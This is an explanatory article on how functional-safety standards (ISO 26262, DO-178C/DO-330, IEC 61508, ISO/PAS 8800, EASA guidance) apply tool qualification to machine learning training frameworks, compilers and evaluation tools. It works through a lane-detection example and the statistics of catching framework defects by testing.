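# Qualification of machine learning training toolchains and software frameworks

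## Software tools, tool errors and the machine learning toolchain

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as steering that moves on its own. Engineers assign each safety function an integrity level based on the risk its failure would bring, and this level sets how rigorous the work must be. The standard for cars is ISO 26262. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and determine which of the standard's requirements apply.

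Most of those requirements concern the product, but some concern the software that engineers use to build it, because a defective tool can cause harm even if it is never shipped with the product. A tool error is a tool malfunction that puts a fault into the product or lets an existing fault go unnoticed. Tool qualification means producing evidence that a tool can be trusted for a stated use in developing a safety-related product.

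Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are an example of a tool that can introduce faults. A programmer can tell a C compiler to insert a safety check before every array access, which stops the program if the access falls outside the array. *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026), a collection of security faults introduced by compilers, describes a case in the compiler Clang. Clang inserted the check where a program read an array element directly, but left it out where the program first computed the element's address and then read from that address. The same out-of-bounds read then went ahead, and a team relying on the checks had no sign that one was missing.

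A compiler can delete a check without making an error. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) presents a compiler stage that removes only the checks it can prove will never fail, so the program stays just as safe. Other deletions are disputed. *SoK* (2018), a survey of tools that catch memory errors, describes how GCC, another C compiler, opened a security hole in a Linux driver by removing a test for a null pointer. The driver used the pointer before testing it. The rules of C let a compiler assume that no program does this with a null pointer, so GCC treated the test as redundant. GCC followed the language rules but went against the programmer's evident intent, and whether this was a tool error depends on which of the two is the standard. When Pradhan and colleagues had two reviewers judge whether each of 429 small programs showed a genuine security fault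 introduced by the compiler, the reviewers disagreed on 60 of them.

A testing tool causes harm when it fails to detect a fault. *torchtest2* (2026), a checker for neural networks, lists real silent bugs (faults that give wrong results without a warning), including an accuracy figure that a script had computed on mismatched arrays. Numerical libraries often expand mismatched arrays to a common shape instead of raising an error. Comparing a column of 1,000 predictions with a row of 1,000 labels then produces a million comparisons, because every prediction is compared with every label. The average of these comparisons depends on how often each answer occurs, not on whether the network classified any particular image correctly. If that average meets the acceptance threshold, a bad network passes the test.

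Tools whose output can never reach the executable code or its data can do neither kind of damage, and IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, puts them in its lowest class, T1. UL (2024), a certification company, gives a text editor as an example. For tools that can do damage, *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) describes the basic choice as verifying the tool's output or using a qualified tool. Qualification holds only for a specific application, and the tool's user is responsible for it even when the supplier provides the evidence.

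### A lane-marking network, from camera to car

Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, written for the chipmaker Renesas, uses lane keeping as an example. The car has to know where it sits relative to the lane, so a neural network looks at each camera image and decides, pixel by pixel, what is lane marking and what is not. Guo assumes an ASIL B goal, to prevent the car from leaving the lane because it steered too little. A typical toolchain looks like this:

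| Step | Typical tool | What enters | What leaves | Runs in the finished car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | Recording software, annotation tool, label-conversion script | Camera footage | Images with a label for every pixel | No |
| Training | PyTorch or TensorFlow | Labelled images, settings, random seed | Trained weights | No |
| Evaluation | Evaluation script | Trained model, labelled images kept out of training | A score | No |
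| Conversion | ONNX exporter | Trained model | The same network in an exchange format | No |
| Quantization | Quantizer | Network, calibration images | Network in 8-bit whole numbers | No |
| Compilation | TensorRT builder, Qualcomm's converter or TVM | Network in the exchange format | Program for one type of chip | No |
| Test of the compiled network | Simulator, or the real hardware with replayed recordings | Compiled network, recorded drives | Pass or fail | No |
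| Execution | Inference runtime | Compiled network, live images | Lane pixels | Yes |

Labelling is mostly done by hand. In CULane, a public set of 133,235 lane images from Beijing, annotators drew a curve along each marking, and a program turned the curves into per-pixel labels. The raw training and validation annotations were wrong until corrected files replaced them in April 2018. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) presents a traffic-sign detector as a worked example. In this example, training the labellers and sampling their work at random guards against labelling errors, and people who took no part in development assemble the final verification images.

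Training sets a network's weights. A network is a long chain of arithmetic steps called operators. A convolution, for example, slides a small grid of numbers over the image, multiplying and adding as it goes. The numbers in these grids are weights. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation using Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (Sai Sidharth D, 2026) presents a network with 6.8 million weights that sorts every pixel of a street scene into one of 19 classes, such as road, pedestrian or traffic sign. This network is closely related to the lane network.

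The training framework runs a batch of images through the network, 16 at a time in this case, and compares the answers with the labels. The loss is a single number for how wrong the answers were. If the network gave the right class of a pixel the probability *p*, Sai Sidharth D's loss for that pixel is

α · (1 − *p*)² · (−log *p*)

where α is larger for rare classes. At *p* = 0.9 a pixel contributes about 0.001α, and at *p* = 0.1 about 1.87α, so the pixels that the network still gets wrong dominate. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. In the simplest form of training, the framework then shifts each weight *w* downhill:

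*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small number (0.01 at the start for the street-scene network). Training repeats this update over 200 passes through the images. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images.

Machine learning toolchains compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. The result can thus depend on the order of the additions, and small changes can be lost. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models, reports a run with 16-bit weights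 in which the loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value.

After evaluation, the network has to be made to fit the car's computer. Sai Sidharth D pruned 40% of the network's channels and then quantized it. Quantization replaces each number with an 8-bit whole number times a shared scale, and the quantizer used 512 calibration images to choose suitable scales. The pruned model shrank from 16.9 to 7.1 megabytes, and its time per image fell from 24.8 to 14.2 milliseconds. Its score, the average overlap between predicted and labelled areas, fell from 73.4% to 72.6%. A further round of training, with a larger network as teacher, raised the score to 73.9%. That round changed the weights again, so any evaluation done at an earlier stage was of a different network.

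The framework then exports the model as an ONNX file, a format that most frameworks can write and many compilers can read. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* describes how TensorRT, the company's compiler and runtime for neural networks, processes this file. A program called the builder reads it and picks the fastest available GPU kernel (a low-level function that runs on the graphics processor) for each layer. Every operator in the model needs TensorRT support or a hand-written plugin. The builder outputs a binary file called an engine. NVIDIA's *TensorRT's Capabilities* explains that, by default, an engine works only with the TensorRT version and the GPU that produced it. Sai Sidharth D used a different converter on the same ONNX file for a Qualcomm chip and got a different program.

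In Guo's account, engineers next test the compiled network on a simulator or on the real hardware before deploying it. Fast simulators only approximate the chip, and bit-accurate ones are slow, so Guo holds that engineers must eventually test on the hardware.

### Development tools and shipped components

TensorRT's builder stays with the developer. Its runtime, the library that loads the engine and executes it, goes into the car. The two come in one package, but they raise separate questions. For the builder, the question is whether it could have produced a wrong engine and whether anyone would have noticed, which is a matter for tool qualification. The runtime is part of the product, and a crash or a wrong result in it can happen on the road, so it has to meet the requirements for product software at the integrity level of the function it serves. (Medical device makers call shipped software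 without adequate development records SOUP, software of unknown provenance.)

A software framework's role depends on how it is used. PyTorch is normally a development tool, but NVIDIA also describes a way of deploying a model inside PyTorch. TensorRT runs the operators it supports, and PyTorch's own code runs the rest. A company that shipped a model this way would include the training framework in its product.

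### Tool error or model insufficiency

If a car drifts across a line because its network missed it, a tool may have malfunctioned somewhere along the chain, or every tool may have worked and the network learned the wrong thing from its data, which is a model insufficiency. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERFNet, a small lane-detection network, scores 91.48% on normal roads in CULane and 46.76% where no line is visible. The annotators had drawn those invisible lanes from context, so the network had to infer markings that the camera could not see. The gap is no evidence of faulty software. Better data might narrow it, or a rule that switches lane keeping off on such roads could keep it from doing harm, but qualifying PyTorch would not help with either.

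The standards also separate the two. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the ISO 26262 series, covers malfunctions but not a system's nominal performance. Hawkins, who applies the newer ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, distinguishes errors caused by insufficiencies of the network from those caused by random hardware failures or systematic faults in the platform that executes it. A fault in a training tool is hard to place in these categories because it originates in defective software but results in a network that learned the wrong thing.

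Loss masks, which are part of the training of language models, make this concrete. The training text consists of conversations, and the model should learn to write the replies, not the questions. The developer therefore gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a mask value *m*, 1 if it counts and 0 if it does not, and the loss becomes

*L* = −Σ *m* · log *p* / Σ *m*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In PyTorch, a developer sets the target of a masked position to an agreed value, −100 by default, and the loss function skips it. Leaving text out is often deliberate and useful. *BanglaBox* (2026), on a Bangla speech generator, compares training with and without a mask over the prompt. Without the mask, the model began its output by parroting the first 1.5 to 2 seconds of the prompt.

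Wen and colleagues found a mask for the language model GLM-5.3-Flash that wrongly excluded the token that ends a reply. The model therefore got no training in when to stop, while the loss on everything else fell as usual. This counts as a tool error because the mask did not match the template and tokenizer in the model's official release, which determine what the training text should be. To a user it would look like a model insufficiency, since the software ran without reporting an error and the fault appeared in the model's behavior. If a developer had written a rule excluding the end token, the software would have worked as instructed, and the same weights would count as an insufficiency caused by a design mistake. Classifying the fault therefore requires a written statement of what the tool should do, which cannot be obtained by inspecting the network.

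Sometimes the statement itself is unclear. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a chat template that lacks the marker showing where replies begin. Some versions of TRL, a widely used training library, stop with an error. Otherwise, the mask that should select the replies for training is all zeros and the model learns nothing, though the loss curve can still look plausible. The user supplied the bad template, much as the Linux programmer supplied the bad pointer code. Still, a tool for safety work ought to reject such input, and one line of code could do this by stopping the run when the mask is all zeros.

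*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a clear averaging error in the training frameworks OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory and in early versions of verl. Suppose one group of 10 tokens has an average loss of 2.0 and another group of 90 tokens has an average loss of 1.0. The average over all tokens is 1.1, but the faulty code would get 1.5 because it averaged the two group averages, weighting the groups equally. The code came from an earlier stage of training, where all groups have the same number of tokens and this method gives the right answer. The same code can therefore be correct in one use and wrong in another, which is a good reason to tie qualification to a stated use.

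### Why nobody can review the weights

If a tool generates source code from a design, an engineer can check the code against the design line by line. This is slow, but it can catch an error whatever its cause. Training produces millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement on its own. Guo considers it almost impossible to tell by examining a network whether it is correct, and thinks that watching it work in an application hardly helps.

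The 2025 draft of IEC 61508's definitions (IEC, 2025) distinguishes direct verification, which depends on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which relies on further tools or on tests after integration. In practice, a network's weights can only be verified indirectly, because someone has to run the network on test images using the framework, an evaluation script and labels, any of which may be wrong. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) observed that the standard was not designed for machine learning. The consequence for tools, according to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), is that errors they introduce or should detect are hard to catch by other means, so several tools may receive ratings that call for qualification.

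There is also no correct set of weights to compare with. Hawkins's procedure trains many different candidate networks and picks one of those that meet the requirements. If a tool error shifts the weights, the new values still look plausible.

Wen and colleagues describe an error in loading an existing model, gpt-oss-20b. The software swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices, but the matrices were square, so their shapes still matched. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the checks for stable training. Amazon's system found the fault by reading the conversion code, and a comparison with the model's reference implementation confirmed it. Testers can also check the output of conversion, quantization and compilation against the original network. Training a new network starts from data, so there is no original to compare it with.

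## How safety standards decide whether a tool must be qualified

The tool rules in safety standards depend largely on whether a tool error could affect the product and whether someone would catch it in time. ISO 26262 gives its procedure in part 8, clause 11. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) takes engineers through it step by step. Bagnara is a professor at the University of Parma and the technical head of BUGSENG, which sells a code checker, so Bagnara has a commercial interest in some of the advice.

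### Describing the use

Engineers first record the tool's name and version, its configuration, the task it performs, the environment it runs in and the highest ASIL of the requirements that its errors could violate. Every later judgement about the tool applies only to the version, configuration and use they recorded.

A tool's configuration matters because it can change what the tool does. The 1999 C standard leaves 112 behaviors for each compiler to define. Even with only two choices for each, Bagnara counts more than 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, possible versions of C. Compiler options select among these versions, so a single changed option can cause a code checker configured for one version to analyze a different program from the one the compiler builds.

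### Rating impact and detection

Engineers next determine the tool impact (TI). They may choose TI1 only if they can argue that no malfunction of the tool could introduce a fault into the product or hide one. Otherwise, they must choose TI2. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, written for users of chip design software, puts most uses of such software in TI2.

Tool error detection (TD) rates how confident the team can be that its process will prevent or catch a tool malfunction. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium, and TD3 means low or unknown. The safeguard can be a later test, a human review, or a second tool whose output engineers compare with the first tool's. A team that has never assessed whether its process would prevent or catch a malfunction therefore gets TD3, the worst rating.

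The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools rated TCL2 or TCL3 require qualification, and tools rated TCL1 do not. The table does not use the ASIL, which matters only later, when the team chooses a qualification method.

The rating applies to a particular use of the tool, so two projects can run the same program and get different ratings. In Bagnara's examples, a team that checks all of a compiler's output by hand can relax the requirements on the compiler or drop them. A team that skips tests because a coding-rules checker found no violations must hold the checker to stricter requirements than a team that runs it as an extra precaution.

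### What TCL1 means

TCL1 looks like a top grade, and sources describe it differently. Siemens calls it a high level of confidence and Bagnara calls it low confidence, though both are describing the same cell of the table. Siemens means confidence that the process will stop an error. Bagnara's wording, which is harder to misuse, refers to the confidence that the project has to place in the tool itself.

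For a tool with TI2, TCL1 means that the team checks the output elsewhere, well enough that it doesn't have to rely on the tool being correct. For example, engineers might export the lane-marking network to ONNX and run both versions on every verification image. If the outputs agree within a justified tolerance, they may be able to argue for TD1, and so for TCL1, however the exporter was developed. If they later drop the comparison, the exporter can move to TD3 and TCL3 even though its code hasn't changed.

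The comparison script must then be trusted instead, and because it could hide a fault, it is TI2 itself. A check is also of little use if it can repeat the tool's mistake. If the exporter and the comparison script call the same faulty routine, both sides of the comparison may be wrong in the same way.

Siemens and Bagnara both object to advertisements for tools that have "achieved" a confidence level, because a supplier does not know what a customer checks downstream. Siemens considers it hard for a supplier to claim TD1 without a full rationale. Bagnara expects expert witnesses to refute a claim such as "TCL1 can be reached" within 30 seconds in court. A supplier can legitimately have a whole design flow assessed, with later steps checking earlier ones. Siemens accepts this but warns that even a slight difference between the assessed flow and the customer's own voids the certification.

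### The four qualification methods

For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four methods. In the table, "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended.

| Method | TCL3, ASIL A–B | TCL3, ASIL C–D | TCL2, ASIL A–C | TCL2, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | ++ | + | ++ |
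| Development to a safety standard | + | ++ | + | ++ in the 2011 edition |

According to Siemens, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 no longer highly recommends development to a safety standard for TCL2. A team planning to rely on this method should check which edition its contract specifies.

The methods are alternatives that a team can combine. A team may use a method marked "+", but it needs a good reason to pass over the highly recommended ones.

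Increased confidence from use is an argument from a tool's track record. The team has to show that people used the same version for the same purpose in a comparable environment, and that somebody systematically recorded its malfunctions. Popularity alone is not enough, because a tool can have a million downloads and still often give wrong results, especially if its typical faults are silent bugs that users never notice and so never report.

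In an evaluation of the development process, an assessor compares the supplier's practices, such as how it handles requirements, reviews and bug reports, with a recognized standard for software processes. Development to a safety standard goes further, because the supplier builds the tool under rules much like those for the product. No safety standard fits tools perfectly, so the supplier must select the relevant requirements and justify the selection.

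Validation means testing the tool against its specification. Bagnara holds that this must happen in the user's environment, with the exact configuration used in production. The team also has to work out how to avoid the malfunctions it finds or limit the damage from them. Bagnara estimates that a proper test suite contains thousands of tests for a coding-rules checker and tens of thousands for a compiler. Few users could write that many, so suppliers sell qualification kits containing tests, document templates and the software to run the tests. Bagnara thinks a good kit can cut the work by a factor of ten to a hundred.

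Siemens chose validation for its own products, arguing that an audit can show that a process exists but not that anyone followed it. One of the company's writers, a former quality engineer, recalls that ignored procedures were the leading cause of defects. The argument has some merit, but tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, and a careful development process can prevent faults in the others. Teams working at ASIL D therefore have good reason to want both validation and a careful development process.

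Each time the tool has a new version, someone must at least review its classification again. Siemens rejects certificates that claim to cover all future versions, since new features and changed development practices can undermine the original argument. After the evaluation and qualification, the team documents both, and an independent party reviews them.

### Aviation

For airborne software, DO-178C starts from what a tool allows its users to leave out. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output as the document prescribes. A companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify it. LDRA's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* explains the three criteria that determine how strict the qualification has to be:

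- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that they could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that automate verification and could miss an error, if the team also uses their output to justify cutting back other verification, or development work that could affect the software.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could miss an error but whose output the team does not use in this way.

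Whether a tool falls under criterion 2 or 3 depends on how much the team uses its result to justify. For example, an analyzer might prove that no calculation in a program can overflow. If the team uses the proof only to replace a manual review for overflows, the analyzer falls under criterion 3. If the team also uses it to justify leaving out the program's overflow guards, the analyzer falls under criterion 2, because a wrong proof would both hide a fault and remove the protection against it.

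LDRA, which sells verification tools, classifies a code generator under criterion 1 but a qualified version of the same generator under criterion 2. The second classification seems inconsistent with LDRA's own description of the criteria. A qualified generator still produces code that runs on the aircraft, and it does not automate verification, so criterion 1 should apply to it as well.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effect would be minor.

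| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5 the user can treat the tool as a black box. The user states what the tool must do in this project (the tool operational requirements), tests whether the installed tool does it, keeps the tool and the records under version control, and reports known problems. LDRA supplies a package for this with a qualification plan, template requirements, test cases with expected results, and a summary for the user to complete.

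TQL-1 requires developers to build the tool almost as rigorously as level A flight software. They write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and check each stage against the one before, often using people who did not do the original work. They must also test the tool's code to the strictest coverage standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "brake if the road is blocked and the car is moving", the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the car brakes.

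A buyer can therefore produce TQL-5 evidence without the supplier's help, but TQL-1 evidence depends on records that only the tool's developers have. LDRA states that testing the tool is the only approach relevant to DO-330. This is true for TQL-5, the level LDRA's own products need, but TQL-1 also sets requirements for how developers build the tool.

Aviation authorities require a tool to be qualified separately for each project, and LDRA notes that a certificate from a testing body such as TÜV does not count under DO-330. However, LDRA recommends TÜV-certified tools to simplify compliance with the automotive standard ISO 26262 and with IEC 61508.

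### IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes according to what their output can affect:

| Class | What the tool can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output cannot contribute to the executable code or its data | Text editor |
| T2 | It supports testing or verification, so it can miss a fault but cannot create one in the executable | Tool that measures test coverage |
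| T3 | Its output can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code or its data | Compiler |

For T2 and T3 tools, the developer of the safety system needs a specification or manual that defines what the tool does. The developer must also assess how far the project relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. T3 tools also require evidence that they conform to their specification or manual, drawn from a suitable combination of successful use in similar projects and documented validation. A validation record covers the tool version, the functions tested, the test cases, the results and any discrepancies.

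Without such evidence, the developer has to control failures that tool faults could cause in the finished system, for example by building the program with two different compilers and comparing how the two versions behave.

New versions of a tool also need qualification, but the developer may reuse earlier evidence after showing that the changes do not affect compatibility and are unlikely to introduce significant new faults. This can take little work when a release has few changes, but it is much harder for a large machine learning library whose releases alter many numerical routines at once.

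The T3 definition includes data as well as code, and a network's weights are data, so the definition as worded covers training frameworks. Their rating under ISO 26262 is more disputed because it also depends on which errors later tests would catch.

### One compiler under all three schemes

An ordinary C compiler used to build the most critical software in a car, an aircraft or an industrial plant shows where the schemes agree and differ.

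| Scheme | Nobody checks the compiled program | The team tests the compiled program on the target |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3, with validation or development to a safety standard highly recommended | Still TI2; TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, depending on how much the tests would catch |
| DO-178C, level A | Criterion 1, so TQL-1 | Normally no qualification, but extra verification of machine code that does not trace back to the source code |
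| IEC 61508 | T3, so evidence of conformity | Still T3, though the tests can help to control the effects of a compiler fault |

In aviation, the right-hand column usually applies. DO-178C already requires tests of the executable program against its requirements, and these tests also verify the compiler's output. Under ISO 26262, the same reasoning could lead to TCL1, but the team has to defend the claim that its tests would very probably expose a compiler error.

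Bagnara gives an example of how such a claim can fail. A function takes a whole number *n*, computes the bitwise AND of *n* with each number from 0 to *n* − 1, and adds up the results. A single test with *n* = 1 executes every line of the source code and, with optimization off, every machine instruction. With the fastest optimization setting, the compiler adds a separate loop that handles four numbers at a time. The program enters this loop only when *n* is 5 or more, so the test would miss an error there.

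The test is even weaker than its coverage suggests. For *n* = 1, the only number combined is 0, so the correct answer is 0, and a compiler that deleted the loop and always returned 0 would pass.

The gap is large in real programs too. Bagnara reports that unit tests with full MC/DC coverage of the source code reach only 50% to 80% MC/DC coverage of the machine code. A team that wants TD1 for its compiler therefore needs more than a coverage report on the source code. It could measure coverage of the machine code, turn off the riskier optimizations, or compare the program with a version built without optimization. Many such tests would not reveal that Clang left out the array check described earlier, because a missing check changes nothing until a program reads outside the array.

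### What the AI documents add

All three schemes assume that engineers can trace the product back to written requirements, but engineers cannot do this for the weights of a trained network. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, lists this as a gap in current certification. Newer documents for cars and aircraft have begun to extend the tool rules to trained networks.

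For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which tailors and extends ISO 26262 for AI. Its clause 15, about five pages long, covers confidence in AI development frameworks and in the software tools for developing models. Separate subclauses cover frameworks (15.4), tools that support the AI safety lifecycle (15.5), and principles for training and evaluating models from data (15.6). ISO describes the treatment of frameworks as an adaptation of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI and functional safety.

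The separate subclause suggests that the drafters did not regard a framework as just another tool. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* nevertheless maintains that the principles of ISO 26262's clause 11 apply directly, including to machine learning frameworks. The two positions are compatible if a framework goes through the usual TI and TD ratings and then has to meet further conditions. Validas sells tool qualification, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a reading that lets it keep using its existing services.

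ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI, such as an annotation program that proposes labels with a neural network. A team that uses such a program to label lane markings has to apply the general rules. ISO lists the December 2024 edition as published and due for revision.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses training tools in objective LM-03 of its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, 2024). EASA asks applicants to record what credit they seek from the software and hardware used for training, and to qualify that setup to match. Applicants seek credit when they ask the authority to accept work as done because a tool was used, so that they need not do it another way. As in DO-178C, an applicant who seeks no credit has little to qualify. The objective is very short, and EASA suggests means of compliance for most of the neighboring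 objectives but not for this one. The concept paper therefore leaves open which tool qualification level (TQL) a training framework would need and what tests would suffice.

For the steps after training, EASA relies more on checking the output. Under objective IMP-04, applicants identify the software and hardware used for each conversion or optimization and validate its effect on the model's behavior. IMP-06 requires them to verify that these steps have not harmed the properties the model must keep. IMP-07 requires them to assess differences between the platform used for training and the one used to verify the converted model, such as different mathematical libraries. EASA waives IMP-07 if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform. Applicants can therefore test on the device instead of making an argument about the tools, much as aircraft makers already do with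 compilers.

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA stresses that it is not definitive. A proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which a person may not be present; EASA (2026) invited comments on it until August 12, 2026. EASA is developing binding rules separately, and has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on these specifications closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

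The industry standard that would fill in the details is still a draft. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so applicants may have the standard some months before the examples.

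According to the 2025 presentation, the first issue will cover only supervised learning in which the model stops learning before it enters service, and only functions up to level C. If regulators apply DO-178C's table to these functions unchanged, a training tool under criterion 1 would need at most TQL-3. TQL-3 is less demanding than TQL-1, but it still calls for requirements, design records and tests of the tool's own code, which a user cannot produce by testing the tool from outside.

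## Classifying training frameworks, data tools and evaluation tools

A training framework such as PyTorch is clearly TI2 under ISO 26262, because the weights it computes go into the car. Sources disagree about its tool error detection (TD) rating, and therefore about whether it needs qualification. Guo, writing for Renesas, rates TensorFlow TD3, and therefore TCL3, in an example where a team trains a network on 500 images and tests it on another 500. Validas holds that training tools often fall into TCL1, and that the tools that need TCL3 are the ones that prepare the data and evaluate the network.

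Renesas and Validas both have a commercial interest in their ratings. Renesas offers its own development tools and support for qualifying them, and Guo describes open-source tools as very difficult to qualify. Validas sells qualification, and a function that computes a score is far easier for it to qualify than PyTorch. Neither company supports its rating with measurements.

### The premises behind the two ratings

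Guo gives the TD3 rating because nobody can review the weights. For code generation, however, Guo says the team can have medium confidence of catching a malfunction, because it would very likely produce code that does not compile. Validas relies on checks of the network's behavior after training, such as cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest).

The disagreement is therefore about testing, and it is narrower than it appears from the ratings. Guo accepts that a team could reach TD1, and so avoid qualification, by using far more images for training and testing. This fits poorly with Guo's own remark that watching a network at work hardly shows whether it is correct. Validas instead requires robust, independent checks for TCL1, and a team could easily meet one condition without the other.

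Sources outside the two companies are also divided. For medical devices, *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) concludes that manufacturers must validate the libraries they use for labelling, preprocessing and training, or at least the functions they call. It treats this as a separate task from validating the network's performance, so good test results would not remove the need to validate the framework. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues instead that standards should address the trained model's properties and not impose a training technique. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) says applicants should keep traceable records of the final network and the certification data, but considers records of the training data and other training artifacts possibly less critical.

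*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, gives no general answer on how to classify the training environment. According to the report, the environment could count as a criterion 1 tool, the strictest kind in aviation, but meeting the requirements might be impossible. TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ files and 3,000 Python files in April 2021, and it runs on proprietary drivers. The report also notes that extensive testing of the network might change the requirements for the environment. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai et al., 2023) proposes extending the aviation criteria for data management and training tools.

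A third automotive argument appears in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, by engineers at the safety consultancy exida. In its worked example, a lane-detection team rates PyTorch and TensorFlow TCL1 because it uses both frameworks and tests the final models extensively. But frameworks pass much of their arithmetic to lower-level libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, as Cima and colleagues describe, so a fault in one of these libraries could affect models from both frameworks in the same way.

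### What a test set can detect

The premise that testing catches framework errors can be checked with some arithmetic. Suppose that 1% of the images a lane network meets show road works, and that a framework defect makes it fail on an extra 2% of those. The defect then causes a failure on 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of all images, or one in 5,000. The probability that *n* randomly chosen test images include at least one such failure is

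*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ

A set of 500 images contains only about five of road works, so the chance is about 10%. Raising it to 95% takes about 15,000 images. Guo is therefore right that 500 images are too few and that more would help.

But the team can see a failure without detecting the defect, because every network makes some errors. Suppose this one would fail on 5% of road-works images even without the defect. Of the 15,000 test images, 150 show road works, so the team can expect seven or eight ordinary failures and three caused by the defect, with nothing to distinguish them. An engineer who looked at all of them would probably conclude that the network needed more training images of road works. The overall error rate is even less help, because the defect adds only 0.02 percentage points to it, while chance alone can easily move a measured rate of 3% by 0.2 points in a test of this size.

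To blame the framework, the team would need to compare the network with one from an unaffected framework. Telling an error rate *p*₁ of 5% from a *p*₂ of 7%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, takes about

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 2,200

road-works images for each network. A random test set would have to contain 220,000 images to include that many. A team that suspected road works could collect them directly, but it usually has no idea which class a defect will affect.

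Even this comparison shows only that two particular networks differ, and correct training runs with different random seeds also produce different networks. If the road-works error rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the team would need about six training runs for each side of the comparison, however many test images it had. Comparing individual training steps with a reference implementation avoids most of this extra training and is a more promising way to reach TD1.

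One can reply on Validas' behalf that the team has no need to find the defect. What matters for safety is whether the network is good enough, and a test can establish this whatever the framework did. Cima and colleagues give some support to this reply. They point out that mathematical guarantees about performance on new data usually do not depend on how training arrived at the weights. In the classical version, the gap between the error on the training data and the error on new data is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

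√( [*d* · log(2*N*/*d*) + log(1/δ)] / *N* )

where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* measures how flexible the type of network is. The framework does not appear in the formula.

The guarantee is far too weak for networks of realistic size. For the street-scene network with 6.8 million weights, limiting the gap to one percentage point would take more than 800 billion images, even if *d* were no larger than the number of weights. In practice, assurance has to come from testing on separate images, and it covers only what the team has tested for.

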